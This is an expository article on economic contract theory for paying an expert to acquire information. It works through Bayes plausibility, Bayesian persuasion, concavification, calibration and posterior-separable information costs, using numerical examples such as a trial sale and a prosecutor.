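# Paying an Expert to Investigate: Contracts over Experiments and the Bayes Plausibility Constraint

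## The problem of hiring someone to find out

People often pay others to find things out for them. A firm hires a consultant to judge whether a new product will make money, or a football club sends a scout to watch a teenager play. Economists study these arrangements in the theory of contracts for information acquisition. The main difficulty is that the buyer usually sees only a report, whose value depends on work she didn't see.

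Economists call the buyer the principal and the expert the agent, and by convention refer to the principal as "she" and the agent as "he". The principal has to make a decision that depends on a fact she doesn't know. The agent can investigate it, at some cost to himself. Before he starts, she offers him a contract, which is a rule that sets his pay according to things both of them can check afterwards, such as what he reported and how well the product sold. If he accepts, he chooses how to investigate, sees the result, and reports to her.

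*Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) opens with a firm that hires a consultant to learn about a product's long-term profitability. The consultant may study anything he likes, such as past launches, customers' habits, or a trial sale in one city, and his choices determine what the firm can learn from him.

### Beliefs before and after

The unknown fact is called the state. Suppose there are two possible states, one in which the product will succeed and one in which it will fail. The prior is the probability that everyone assigns to each state before any investigation, say one half each.

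An experiment is any way of investigating, from a laboratory test to a week of phone calls. In the theory, only the probability of each result in each state matters. The trial sale, for example, goes well with probability 0.9 if the product is going to succeed. If the product is going to fail, the trial still goes well with probability 0.3, because novelty attracts buyers for a month or two.

Now the trial goes well. Out of 100 such products, 50 are successes, and 45 of those have good trials. The other 50 are failures, and 15 of those have good trials too. So 60 products have good trials and 45 of the 60 succeed. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in probabilities:

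P(success | good trial) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

This new belief is the posterior. After a bad trial, which happens 40 times in 100, only 5 of the 40 products succeed, so the posterior is 1/8. The trial therefore leads to a posterior of 3/4 with probability 0.6 and 1/8 with probability 0.4. Economists call these beliefs and their probabilities the distribution of posteriors. The probability-weighted average of the two beliefs is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which equals the prior. Bayes' rule guarantees that the average posterior equals the prior for every experiment, a requirement called Bayes plausibility.

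The agent chooses the experiment but cannot control its result. A consultant can choose a trial that will probably look good, but then a good result will change a sensible reader's belief very little.

### What the payment has to get him to do

If the firm pays a flat fee, the consultant collects it whether or not he runs the trial. He has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to investigate, so he will have nothing to report. The payment therefore has to make investigating worthwhile for him.

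Suppose the firm assumes that confident conclusions come from hard work, so it pays more the closer the report is to certainty. The consultant then does best by claiming to be certain without investigating. The payment must therefore also make an honest report his best choice.

An agent who works hard and tells the truth may still have worked on the wrong question. Leonard Savage gave an example in a 1971 article on eliciting probabilities. Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, reproduces the last part of that article at length with a commentary. In the example, a respondent must state the probabilities that a game ends in a win, a loss or a tie, and the contract pays him almost nothing if the game is tied, whatever he said. The contract may still be a proper scoring rule, which is a payment based on the report and the true state that makes stating his real belief a best choice.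 But he has little reason to think hard about ties, so he will put his effort into the chance of a win given that there is no tie. That suits a questioner who mostly cares who wins, but not one who particularly wanted to know about ties. Savage advised that the rule should make the respondent "work hardest at what the questioner most wants to know".

The payment must induce the agent to investigate, to do so in the way the principal wants, and to report honestly. Designing for each goal separately may not be enough, because the agent can deviate on several at once. A consultant might run a cheaper trial than the one the firm asked for and then report as if he had run the expensive one. A contract can deter each of these deviations on its own and still leave the combination profitable.

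How hard it is to get an honest report depends on the kind of evidence. Yoder (2022) points out in *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers* that American law requires drug companies to register their clinical trials and report the results in a public database. A vaccine developer therefore can't easily invent a result, and economists call this kind of evidence hard. Scouting reports are much harder to check. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Buying Opinions*, quote an FC Barcelona scout's report on a player's running style, balance and control, and nobody can verify that the scout really saw what he wrote down. Clubs get around this by tying pay to a later event. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) cite a baseball scout with a word-of-mouth deal that paid $5,000 if the team drafted or signed a player it didn't already have information on.

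### Deciding what to learn about

The classic model of hidden work, which economists call moral hazard, is about production. A salesman chooses how hard to work, and his employer can't see his effort, so she pays him based on his sales, which rise with effort. Treating a consultant as a salesman whose product is information is a mistake for two reasons.

One difference between hiring a consultant and hiring a salesman is that the consultant doesn't affect the thing he studies. Xia notes that production changes how likely the outcomes are, while information leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged. A trial sale in one city, for example, doesn't make the product better. So a bonus that the firm pays whenever the product succeeds, regardless of what the consultant said, gives him no reason to find anything out, although it would motivate a salesman. To motivate the consultant, his pay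 in a given state has to depend on his report.

The other is that a single number for effort can't fully describe an investigation. Yoder's example is a vaccine trial. The company chooses how many people to enrol, which is roughly an effort level. It also chooses whether the control group gets a placebo or an existing treatment, and whether the trial counts all infections or only severe disease. Similarly, a lawyer hired to investigate the other side's liability chooses which witnesses to question and which documents to seek, as well as how many hours to work, so two lawyers who work the same hours can learn quite different things.

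In the newer models the agent may therefore pick any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. This is a strong assumption, and not every paper makes it. Whitmeyer and Zhang mention work by Bizzotto and coauthors in which the agent's only alternative to the requested experiment is a default one. The contract then has to make the requested experiment at least as good for the agent as the default, rather than at least as good as every other possible experiment.

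No real consultant can run every experiment. Yoder accounts for this by assuming that every experiment is available in principle but some may be prohibitively expensive. That seems a fair way to model it, though the principal then needs to know roughly what each possible line of inquiry would cost the agent, including the ones she doesn't want. Gabriel Carroll drops that requirement in a 2019 paper that Whitmeyer and Zhang discuss. His principal has only limited knowledge of how the agent can learn, and she judges each contract by the worst that could happen under it.

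The principal's problem has two parts, as in the classic model. First, she finds the cheapest contract that gets the agent to run a given experiment and report honestly. Then, knowing what every experiment would cost her, she chooses which one to buy. Whitmeyer and Zhang concentrate on the first part, as most papers on moral hazard do.

### Where the theory comes from

The oldest strand is belief elicitation, the study of how to get people to state their beliefs truthfully. Savage traced proper scoring rules back to a meteorological statistician, Glenn Brier, and his examples of experts were a weatherman, a doctor, a lawyer and a geologist looking for oil. In this work the expert mostly has an opinion already, and the problem is getting him to report it accurately. Savage recognised that forming the opinion also takes effort. In a passage that Sono reprints, Savage observed that the right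 incentive depends partly on how hard the opinion is to form. He added that choosing a rule to draw out the right effort on each part of the task is "particularly subtle", but he did not take the problem further.

In the 1980s economists focused on the work an expert must do to find things out. Lambert (1986), in *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects*, studied an executive who must spend effort to learn how profitable various projects are and then pick one. He showed that the executive and the principal won't always agree on which project is best, so the firm may end up with too much risky investment or too little. *Delegated Expertise* (1987), by Demski and Sappington, gave the field its name. It showed that a problem arises even when carrying out a plan takes no effort from the expert. The principal will want to base the expert's pay on the outcome of his decision, because the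 outcome is evidence of how well he planned, but this can distort the decision.

Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, combined the two strands. His agent forecasts the mean of an uncertain quantity and can make the forecast more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision. The principal observes neither the cost nor the precision, so the contract must secure "both truthful revelation and an appropriate degree of learning". These are two of the three jobs, and the remaining one doesn't arise in his model because the agent chooses only how precise to be and has no choice about what to learn.

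The tools for analyzing that choice came from work on a different question. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies how a prosecutor who wants a conviction should investigate when the law obliges him to report everything he finds. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, and the paper shows that these decisions amount to choosing a distribution of posteriors. The model rules out transfers. The prosecutor cares what the judge decides, but a hired expert may not care what his client decides. If a contract makes the expert's pay depend on what he finds or reports, he values some posteriors above others and chooses among experiments much as the prosecutor does.

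Papers that combine payments with a free choice of experiment date from about 2017. That year Daniel Rappoport and Valentin Somma studied an agent whose posterior is verifiable, so the principal can base payment on it directly. Yoder, working at the same time, added an agent who knows his own costs better than the principal does. In *Buying Opinions*, the principal can't verify the agent's findings but can base payment on the true state once it is revealed. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Researchers* (2023) returns to vaccine testing, with a researcher who may choose any experiment at a private cost and is paid before anyone knows the truth. In Xia's model, a firm also has to pay before the truth is known, so it bases payment on noisy signs of it, such as early sales and customer satisfaction. In computer science, Shao and a coauthor (2025) compared a principal who eventually observes the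 true state with one who gets only noisy feedback about it.

These papers differ mostly in what the principal can observe and pay on, and their answers differ accordingly.

### A small example

In a simple example, there are two equally likely states, and x is the believed probability of the first, so the prior is x = 1/2. The principal chooses between two actions, one suited to each state. She earns 2 if her action matches the state and 0 otherwise. At belief x, she chooses the action suited to the likelier state and expects to earn 2 × max(x, 1 − x). With no information, she expects to earn 1.

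An experiment costs the agent the average of (x − 1/2)² over the posteriors x it may produce, so an experiment that never moves the belief from 1/2 costs nothing. If the first state is "the product succeeds", the trial sale produces a posterior of 3/4 with probability 0.6 and 1/8 with probability 0.4, so it costs 0.6 × 1/16 + 0.4 × 9/64, or about 0.094.

Here is the trial next to two other experiments. The balanced test is right three times in four, whichever state is true. The strict test never passes a product that will fail, but it passes only two in five that will succeed.

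| Experiment | Posteriors, with probabilities | Cost to the agent | Principal's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Trial sale | 3/4 (0.6), 1/8 (0.4) | 0.094 | 1.6 |
| Balanced test | 3/4 (0.5), 1/4 (0.5) | 0.0625 | 1.5 |
| Strict test | 1 (0.2), 3/8 (0.8) | 0.0625 | 1.4 |

The balanced test and the strict test cost the agent the same, so they would be identical in an effort model that recorded only his costs. This principal prefers the balanced test. A more cautious firm, which launches only when it is at least 90 percent sure of success, would want the strict one, because the balanced test can never raise its belief above 3/4 and so would be useless to it. The agent has no reason of his own to prefer either, so if the principal wants a particular test, her contract has to make it the better choice for him.

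## Bayes plausibility: which beliefs an experiment can produce

Bayes' rule requires only that an experiment's posteriors average to the prior, as the trial sale's did. For any list of posteriors and probabilities whose probability-weighted average equals the prior, some experiment produces exactly those posteriors with those probabilities. Economists can therefore model the agent as choosing a distribution of posteriors directly, without describing witnesses, samples or control groups.

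### The theorem in both directions

Write p(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, and suppose it is above zero for every state. An experiment produces result s with probability π(s | ω) when the state is ω. The overall probability of the result is

τ(s) = Σ over ω of π(s | ω) p(ω),

and Bayes' rule gives the posterior after it:

qₛ(ω) = π(s | ω) p(ω) / τ(s).

Now multiply each posterior by its probability and add up over the results. The τ(s) cancels, which leaves

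Σ over s of τ(s) qₛ(ω) = p(ω) × Σ over s of π(s | ω) = p(ω),

because in any given state the probabilities of the results add up to one. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) state this as the fact that beliefs are a martingale, which means that the expected future belief equals the present one. Someone who expected the evidence to raise his belief on average should have raised it already.

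For the other direction, start with a list of posteriors qₛ and probabilities τ(s) that average to the prior, and define

π(s | ω) = qₛ(ω) τ(s) / p(ω).

These numbers are nonnegative, and in each state ω they add up to p(ω)/p(ω) = 1 because the posteriors average to the prior, so they define an experiment. The overall probability of result s is the sum of qₛ(ω) τ(s) over the states, which is τ(s), and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior qₛ(ω). Kamenica and Gentzkow use this formula to prove their central proposition, but the result is older. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, call it the Splitting Lemma and trace it to Blackwell in 1951 and to Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games.

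For each state, the agent's average probability after the experiment must equal the prior probability. Suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1, each with prior probability one third. If the agent ended up certain of −1 half the time and certain of 1 the other half, the expected state would be 0, as it is under the prior. But the average probability of state 0 would be zero instead of one third, so no experiment can produce these beliefs.

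With two states, if the experiment can produce posteriors l and h, where l < p < h and p is the prior, the probability of h must be (p − l)/(h − l). Moving either posterior further from the prior while holding the other fixed therefore makes it less likely. For any x above the prior, the chance of reaching a belief of x or more can't exceed p/x. For example, a firm that starts with a belief of 1/2 that a project will succeed has at most a 5/9 chance of becoming at least 90 percent sure of success, however much it pays its consultant.

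The theorem assumes that the agent can run any experiment, including one that fully reveals the state. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this assumption is harmless because the state can be defined as the result of the best available investigation. That definition works less well for a contract that pays based on how the product eventually sold, since there may be no investigation today that reveals future sales. Yoder's approach of assigning a prohibitive cost to impossible experiments seems better for such a contract.

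### The prosecutor

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example, the judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence (ties are assumed to go in the prosecutor's favour). The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start with a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge always acquits if the prosecutor doesn't investigate, and convicts 30 defendants in 100 if his investigation always reveals the truth.

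He can do better than that. He wants her belief to reach 0.5 as often as possible, and the limit p/x caps this at 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent. To reach the cap he needs her belief to be exactly 0.5 whenever she convicts and 0 whenever she acquits. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, so an experiment with these posteriors exists, and the formula builds it:

| Result | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Overall probability | Posterior for guilt |
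|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Exonerating | 0 | 1 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 4/7 | 0.4 | 0 |

Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones look guilty, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, and knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation as he did, but still convicts all 60.

The judge would be right in 70 cases out of 100 if she acquitted everybody. With the investigation she is still right in 70, through 40 acquittals and 30 convictions. The evidence therefore changes her belief a good deal but has no value to her. A firm that paid its consultant only when it launched a product would give him much the same incentives as this prosecutor has.

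### Concavification

The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the judge's belief x is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. On a graph of this payoff against x, an experiment with two posteriors corresponds to two points, and its expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the line segment joining them. The prosecutor uses the points at beliefs 0 and 0.5, and the segment between them has height 0.6 at the prior of 0.3.

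Drawing the best segment for every possible prior gives a new function, equal to 2x up to 0.5 and to 1 afterwards. It is the lowest concave function that lies on or above the payoff, and replacing the payoff with it is called concavification. Its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff that any experiment can achieve. If the payoff is already concave, every segment lies on or below the graph, so no experiment does better than running none. If the payoff is convex, full revelation is best.

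A short argument confirms that no experiment beats 60 percent. The line 2x lies on or above the prosecutor's payoff at every belief x. His expected payoff from any experiment is therefore at most the average of 2x over the posteriors, which is 0.6 because x averages to 0.3. *The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) turns this argument into a general method. It treats the line as a set of prices for the states, here 0 for innocence and 2 for guilt, so the line's height at a belief is the expected price. The method looks for the line with the lowest expected price at the prior among all those that lie on or above the payoff. An optimal experiment then produces only beliefs at which that line touches the payoff, here 0 and 0.5.

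The touching argument also explains why, with n states, an optimal experiment needs no more than n posteriors. With two states, beliefs lie on a line. If the prior is an average of five touching beliefs, it is also an average of two of them, one on each side (or it is one of the five). With three states, beliefs fill a triangle and three are enough. Carathéodory's theorem extends the count to any n. Dropping the surplus beliefs doesn't change the average height, because the touching points all lie on the same line or plane, whose height at the prior is fixed.

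The prosecutor may need even fewer results if the judge has few actions to choose from. If two results both lead the judge to acquit, the prosecutor can merge them into one. The merged belief is an average of two beliefs at which acquitting was best, so acquitting is still best.

### Payments that move only money

For contracts, the most useful consequence of the constraint concerns payments that are affine in the posterior, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of each state's probability. Suppose that the posterior q is verifiable and the principal pays

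t(q) = a + Σ over ω of b(ω) q(ω).

Averaging this payment over the posteriors of any experiment leaves a unchanged and replaces each q(ω) with its mean, p(ω), so the expected payment is a + Σ b(ω) p(ω). This amount doesn't depend on the experiment, so the agent expects the same payment whether he runs the most thorough study available or none at all.

The small example from the previous section makes a good check. Its prior is 1/2, so a payment of 10 + 4x should be worth 12 under every experiment:

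| Experiment | Payments, with probabilities | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 (1) | 12 |
| Trial sale | 13 (0.6), 10.5 (0.4) | 12 |
| Balanced test | 13 (0.5), 11 (0.5) | 12 |
| Strict test | 14 (0.2), 11.5 (0.8) | 12 |

The principal can add such a payment to any contract, or subtract it, without changing which experiment the agent prefers. She can use it to raise his pay until he accepts the job, or to reduce his pay to the least he would accept.

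Only affine payments have the same expected value under every experiment. To see why, suppose that t has this property. Take any belief q, and any two beliefs that average to q with some weights. Since the prior gives every state some probability, there is an experiment that reaches q with a small positive probability, and another that is identical except that it splits q into the two beliefs. The expected payments are equal only if t(q) is the weighted average of t at the two beliefs, and a function for which that always holds is affine. An agent's preference between experiments therefore depends only on the curvature of his payment and the cost of each experiment to him.

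An affine payment can also take the form of a bet on the state. The payment 10 + 4x equals 14x + 10(1 − x), which is the expected value, at belief x, of receiving 14 in the first state and 10 in the second. Dworczak and Kolotilin's price lists use the same equivalence. The bonus for a successful product, which gave the consultant no reason to investigate, is such a bet.

The two forms of payment differ when the principal sees only the agent's report. If she pays 10 + 4x based on the x he reports, he will report x = 1 and collect 14. If she pays 14 or 10 depending on the state, his report doesn't affect his pay, so he gains nothing by lying. When she can't verify his findings, therefore, only the payment based on the state is safe to add. Both forms also assume that the agent values each extra dollar equally and that the principal can charge him instead of paying him if necessary.

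Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same cancellation in an example about lobbying. A politician sets a policy equal to her expectation of the socially best one, ω. A lobbyist wants the policy to be αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed policy that his industry favours, and he loses the square of any distance from it. As a function of the politician's belief, his expected payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of her expectation, plus affine terms. The expectation of ω² is one of the affine terms because, although it squares the state, it is still a weighted sum of probabilities. If α is above one half, the payoff is convex and the lobbyist funds a study that reveals everything, whereas if α is below one half, he funds no study. The industry's favourite policy ω* has no effect on this choice.

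### More informative means more spread out

Bayes plausibility requires the posteriors to average to the prior, but it does not fix their spread. Both an experiment that leaves beliefs at the prior and one that reveals the state satisfy it.

Economists compare experiments using David Blackwell's ordering. One experiment is more informative than another if every decision maker, whatever she has at stake, does at least as well with it. This holds exactly when the less informative experiment's distribution of posteriors can be turned into the other's by splitting some posteriors, each into beliefs that average back to the original posterior. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a mean-preserving spread. Arieli and colleagues give an equivalent condition, also from Blackwell, that the average of every convex function is at least as high under the more spread-out distribution.

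Convex functions appear because a decision maker chooses the best action at each belief. Any fixed action gives her an expected payoff that is affine in the belief, so her payoff from the best action is the maximum of several affine functions, which is convex. Splitting a belief into posteriors that average back to it therefore never lowers her expected payoff.

The balanced test produces posteriors of 3/4 and 1/4 with equal probability. Splitting the lower posterior into 3/4 with probability 0.2 and 1/8 with probability 0.8 keeps its average at 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.25, as required. The belief is then 3/4 with probability 0.6 and 1/8 with probability 0.4, the same distribution as the trial sale. The trial sale is therefore more informative than the balanced test, and no firm would prefer the balanced test if the two cost it the same.

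The strict test, with posteriors 1 and 3/8, can't be ranked as more or less informative than the trial sale. It sometimes produces certainty, which the trial sale never does and which no further splitting of 1 and 3/8 could undo. But the trial sale sometimes lowers the belief to 1/8, and the strict test never lowers it below 3/8. Which is better depends on the decision, so a principal can't simply ask for "more information" and leave the rest to the agent.

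### Honesty and calibration

Bayes plausibility describes the beliefs that an experiment produces, not the beliefs that an expert reports. A forecaster is calibrated if, when he says 75 percent, the event happens about 75 percent of the time. Suppose a consultant does many jobs, each with a prior of 1/2. In every row below, his reports average to exactly 1/2.

| What he does | What he reports | Honest | Calibrated | Useful to the client |
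|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the balanced test | 3/4 or 1/4, as found | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs the balanced test | 1/2 every time | No | Yes | No |
| Runs the balanced test | 1 for 3/4, and 0 for 1/4 | No | No | Yes, if she knows he exaggerates |
| Nothing | 1/2 every time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nothing | 3/4 or 1/4, by tossing a coin | No | No | No |

So a client who checks only that the average report is right learns almost nothing about her consultant. Checking calibration is a stricter test. It would expose a consultant who chooses his reports by tossing a coin, because the products he rates at 3/4 succeed half the time. But it still doesn't distinguish a consultant who investigates and reports truthfully from one who does no work and always reports 1/2.

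Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study which forecasts can pass a calibration test. In their example, tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 0.8. An honest forecaster says 80 percent after a rainy day and 20 percent after a dry one. A second forecaster blurs these into 60 and 40 percent, and a third announces 100 and 0 percent. Over the ten days they tabulate, it rains on three of the five days with a 60 percent forecast and two of the five with a 40 percent forecast, so the blurred forecasts pass the test. The honest forecasts also pass, but the extreme ones fail.

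Their general result is that, for processes whose statistics are stable over time, an informed expert can pass the calibration test in the long run with exactly those distributions of forecasts that are mean-preserving contractions of the honest one. In a contraction, the reverse of a spread, the expert merges some of his honest forecasts into their average. He can therefore discard information but can't pretend to have more than he does. Jain and Perchet also recall Foster and Vohra's 1998 result that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can still stay calibrated, so calibration is poor evidence of expertise. Checking it also takes a long record, which a firm that hires a consultant once doesn't have.

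In practice a test allows some error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, ask what a self-interested predictor would do with a small error budget when the reader takes every prediction at face value. With no error allowed, the problem is ordinary Bayesian persuasion. With a small error allowed and a payoff that depends only on the prediction, the predictor does best by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones and reporting those in between accurately. For example, if the prosecutor may be off by 0.05 on average, he can announce "50 percent" for 70 defendants in 100 when only 30 of those 70 are guilty. The true figure is about 43 percent, so he is off by about 0.07 in seven tenths of the cases, which averages to the allowed 0.05. Convictions rise from 60 to 70.

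### When the two sides start from different priors

So far the principal and the agent have shared a prior. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) lets them openly disagree about the prior while agreeing on how likely each result is in each state. Each person still expects their own posterior to equal their prior on average, but may expect the other person's posterior to differ on average from that person's prior.

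In one example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. His effort equals the benefit he expects, which is initially 1.7. She expects only 1.1, so she thinks a test that fully revealed the benefit would discourage him. Instead she commissions a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. His effort falls to 1.5 if it is and rises to about 1.83 if it isn't. He thinks the result that raises his effort has probability 0.6, so his expected effort before the test is still 1.7. She thinks that result has probability 0.9, so she expects his effort to average 1.8.

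Her payoff here is affine in his belief, and with a common prior no experiment could have helped her. Affine payments are therefore no longer neutral when people disagree about the prior and one person's pay depends on another's belief. A bet on the state, by contrast, still gives the agent no reason to favour any experiment, but it is no longer a pure transfer. If the consultant thinks success has probability 0.8 and the firm thinks 0.5, a bonus of 10 for success is worth 8 to him but costs the firm only 5 by its own estimate.

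Having different priors doesn't enlarge the set of experiments. Alonso and Câmara show that the receiver's posterior is a transformation of the sender's, and that the transformation is the same for every experiment. One multiplies the sender's posterior probability of each state by the ratio of the receiver's prior to the sender's prior for that state, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. One can therefore write the problem in terms of the sender's beliefs and concavify as usual.

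### Readers who misjudge the evidence

de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, handle many errors of reasoning in a similar way. They look for updating rules under which the reader's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct posterior, whatever experiment produced it. The correct posteriors must still average to the prior, and the distortion then turns them into the beliefs that the reader actually holds.

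Suppose the judge is conservative and moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior. For her belief to reach 0.5, the correct posterior must be 0.7, which the prosecutor can produce only 0.3/0.7, or 43 percent, of the time. Her belief is 0.5 after one result and 0.15 after the other, so her expected belief still equals her prior of 0.3. Now suppose instead that she neglects base rates by taking the square root of the prior odds before she applies the evidence. The prosecutor can then secure a conviction about 76 percent of the time, and her expected belief is 0.38. A payment that is affine in the judge's belief remains neutral with the conservative judge but not with the judge who neglects base rates, because only the conservative judge's distortion is affine.

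The conservative judge also shows that a correct average doesn't prove anyone is using Bayes' rule. De Clippel and Zhang give a starker example, a reader who learns nothing unless the experiment reveals the state for certain. Her beliefs also average to the prior, but no fixed distortion describes them, because how she interprets a result depends on the rest of the experiment. De Clippel and Zhang's method also doesn't cover correlation neglect, where someone counts two copies of the same evidence as independent.

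### Several people's beliefs at once

If a principal hires two consultants who share a prior and see the same result, they hold the same belief and the usual constraint is enough. If each sees something different, meeting the constraint for each consultant separately is not enough. Arieli and colleagues give a counterexample with a prior of 1/2. Half of the time the first consultant is certain that the state is high and the second is certain that it is low, and the other half of the time they swap. Each consultant's beliefs average to 1/2, but no experiments could produce this pattern, because one consultant would always be certain of something false.

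The restriction still allows sharp disagreement. Herings, Karos and Kerman (2023), in *Belief inducibility and informativeness*, show that a combination of beliefs can occur with positive probability as long as there is at least one state that nobody has ruled out. So one consultant may be certain of success while the other thinks failure almost certain, though this can't happen often.

A symmetric example shows how often two honest experts can disagree. Suppose each expert ends up assigning a product a 0.9 or 0.1 probability of success, with equal probability, and consider 100 products of which 50 succeed. The first expert assigns 0.9 to 45 of the successes. The second assigns 0.1 to only 5 of them, so both assign 0.9 to at least 40. By the same reasoning, both assign 0.1 to at least 40 of the failures, so the experts must agree on at least 80 of the 100 products. If their posteriors are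 instead 0.75 and 0.25, the minimum is 50, and at that minimum one expert's posterior gives no information about the other's.

For the general case, Arieli and colleagues imagine a dealer in tickets that pay 1 in the high state. He trades with each person at the price that person considers fair. Nobody expects to gain or lose, so the dealer can't expect a profit. A joint distribution of beliefs is possible exactly when no such trading scheme would give him an expected profit. In the counterexample, he would buy at 0 from one person and sell at 1 to the other. Independent beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1 are possible for two people but not for three, so checking people two at a time is not enough. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) calls the set of possible joint distributions effectively intractable with two or more people, though the distributions within each state remain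 simple.

### When n posteriors are not enough

The rule that n states need only n posteriors holds when the only constraint is on the average posterior. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a client gets 1 if she ends up certain of the state and 0 otherwise. The cost of an experiment is the average of (x − 1/2)², as before, and is capped at 1/8. Revealing the state costs 1/4, which exceeds the cap. The best experiment within the cap that has two posteriors produces 0 with probability 1/3 and 3/4 otherwise, so the client is certain a third of the time. But the agent could instead toss a coin, investigate fully on heads and do nothing on tails. This also costs 1/8, but it makes the client certain half of the time and has three posteriors, 0, 1/2 and 1.

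Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Constrained Information Design*, prove the general bound. With N states and K extra constraints, each on the average of some function of the posterior, an optimal experiment needs at most N + K posteriors. They build on Le Treust and Tomala, who had found that putting a price on the constraint, subtracting it from the payoff and concavifying the result does not prove that N posteriors suffice. In the coin-toss example the right price is 4 per unit of cost. At that price the beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1 all give a net payoff of zero, and every other belief gives less. Full revelation and no investigation are therefore both optimal in the priced problem, but full revelation exceeds the cap and no investigation leaves the whole budget unspent. Only a mixture of the two spends exactly 1/8, and it needs all three beliefs.

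An inequality constraint that doesn't bind never requires an additional posterior, and even one that binds may not. Doval and Skreta return to the prosecutor example and give the judge an outside source of information, which she will consult instead unless the prosecutor's investigation is worth at least as much to her. His investigation must then have some value to her, unlike in the original example, but two possible results are still enough.

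## What an experiment costs and what the agent will choose

In the small example, the agent's cost was the average of (x − 1/2)² over the posteriors he might reach. Yoder, Xia, and Whitmeyer and Zhang all assume a cost of this kind, which economists call posterior-separable. Xia describes it as a price attached to each posterior. If an experiment leads to posterior qₛ with probability τ(s), it costs

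C = κ × Σ over s of τ(s) c(qₛ),

where c(q) is the price of belief q, and a larger κ makes every investigation dearer. The price of the prior is zero, so learning nothing is free. The function c is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, introduced the general class as an alternative to the one formula, based on entropy, that most applied work had used.

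In the small example, the balanced test's posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4 each have a price of 1/16, so the test costs 1/16. Full revelation costs 1/4, four times as much, because its posteriors of 0 and 1 each have a price of 1/4.

If one experiment is more informative than another, it costs at least as much, because it splits the other's posteriors. Since c is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average price of the beliefs after a split is at least the price of the original belief. For example, the trial sale splits the balanced test's lower posterior, which doubles the price of that branch from 1/16 to 1/8. An experiment that costs more is not always more informative, since the trial sale costs more than the strict test without being more informative than it.

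### Entropy, squares and likelihood ratios

Economists mostly use three forms of c. For two equally likely states, and up to a scaling constant, they are:

- Quadratic: (x − 1/2)²
- Entropy: x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) + ln 2
- Log-likelihood ratio: (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table scales all three so that the balanced test costs 0.0625, and gives the costs of more accurate tests that are equally reliable in both states.

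| How often the test is right | Quadratic | Entropy | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 90% | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.200 |
| 99% | 0.240 | 0.304 | 0.512 |
| 100% | 0.250 | 0.331 | infinite |

The three nearly agree about modest tests and disagree completely about certainty.

Entropy is Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, and the entropy cost is the expected fall in it. Christopher Sims brought it into economics to describe people with limited attention. The log-likelihood cost comes from Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, who started from what a cost ought to satisfy. Running two independent experiments should cost the sum of their separate costs, and an experiment that works only half the time should cost half as much. Together with two technical conditions, these requirements leave only one formula:

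C = Σ over i, j of βᵢⱼ × Σ over s of π(s | i) ln(π(s | i)/π(s | j)).

The inner sum measures how strongly, on average, the results favour state i over state j when i is true. The coefficient βᵢⱼ is the cost of telling i from j.

Under this formula, calling 100 customers costs ten times as much as calling 10. The entropy cost grows much more slowly. Pomatto and colleagues consider a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80 percent of the time or one that lands heads 20 percent of the time. With the entropy cost, one flip costs 0.19, and an endless series of flips, which reveals the bias for certain, costs 0.69, only about 3.6 times as much. They explain the difference with the example of a newspaper. Entropy is meant to measure the reader's effort in taking in the news, while their own formula is meant to measure the newspaper's expense in gathering it.

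Most consultants gather news in this sense, so the log-likelihood cost seems the better default for a trial sale or a phone survey. Entropy seems the better default for an analyst who reads files the firm already owns. A drawback of the log-likelihood cost is that it makes the strict test infinitely expensive, because any product that passes is certain to succeed.

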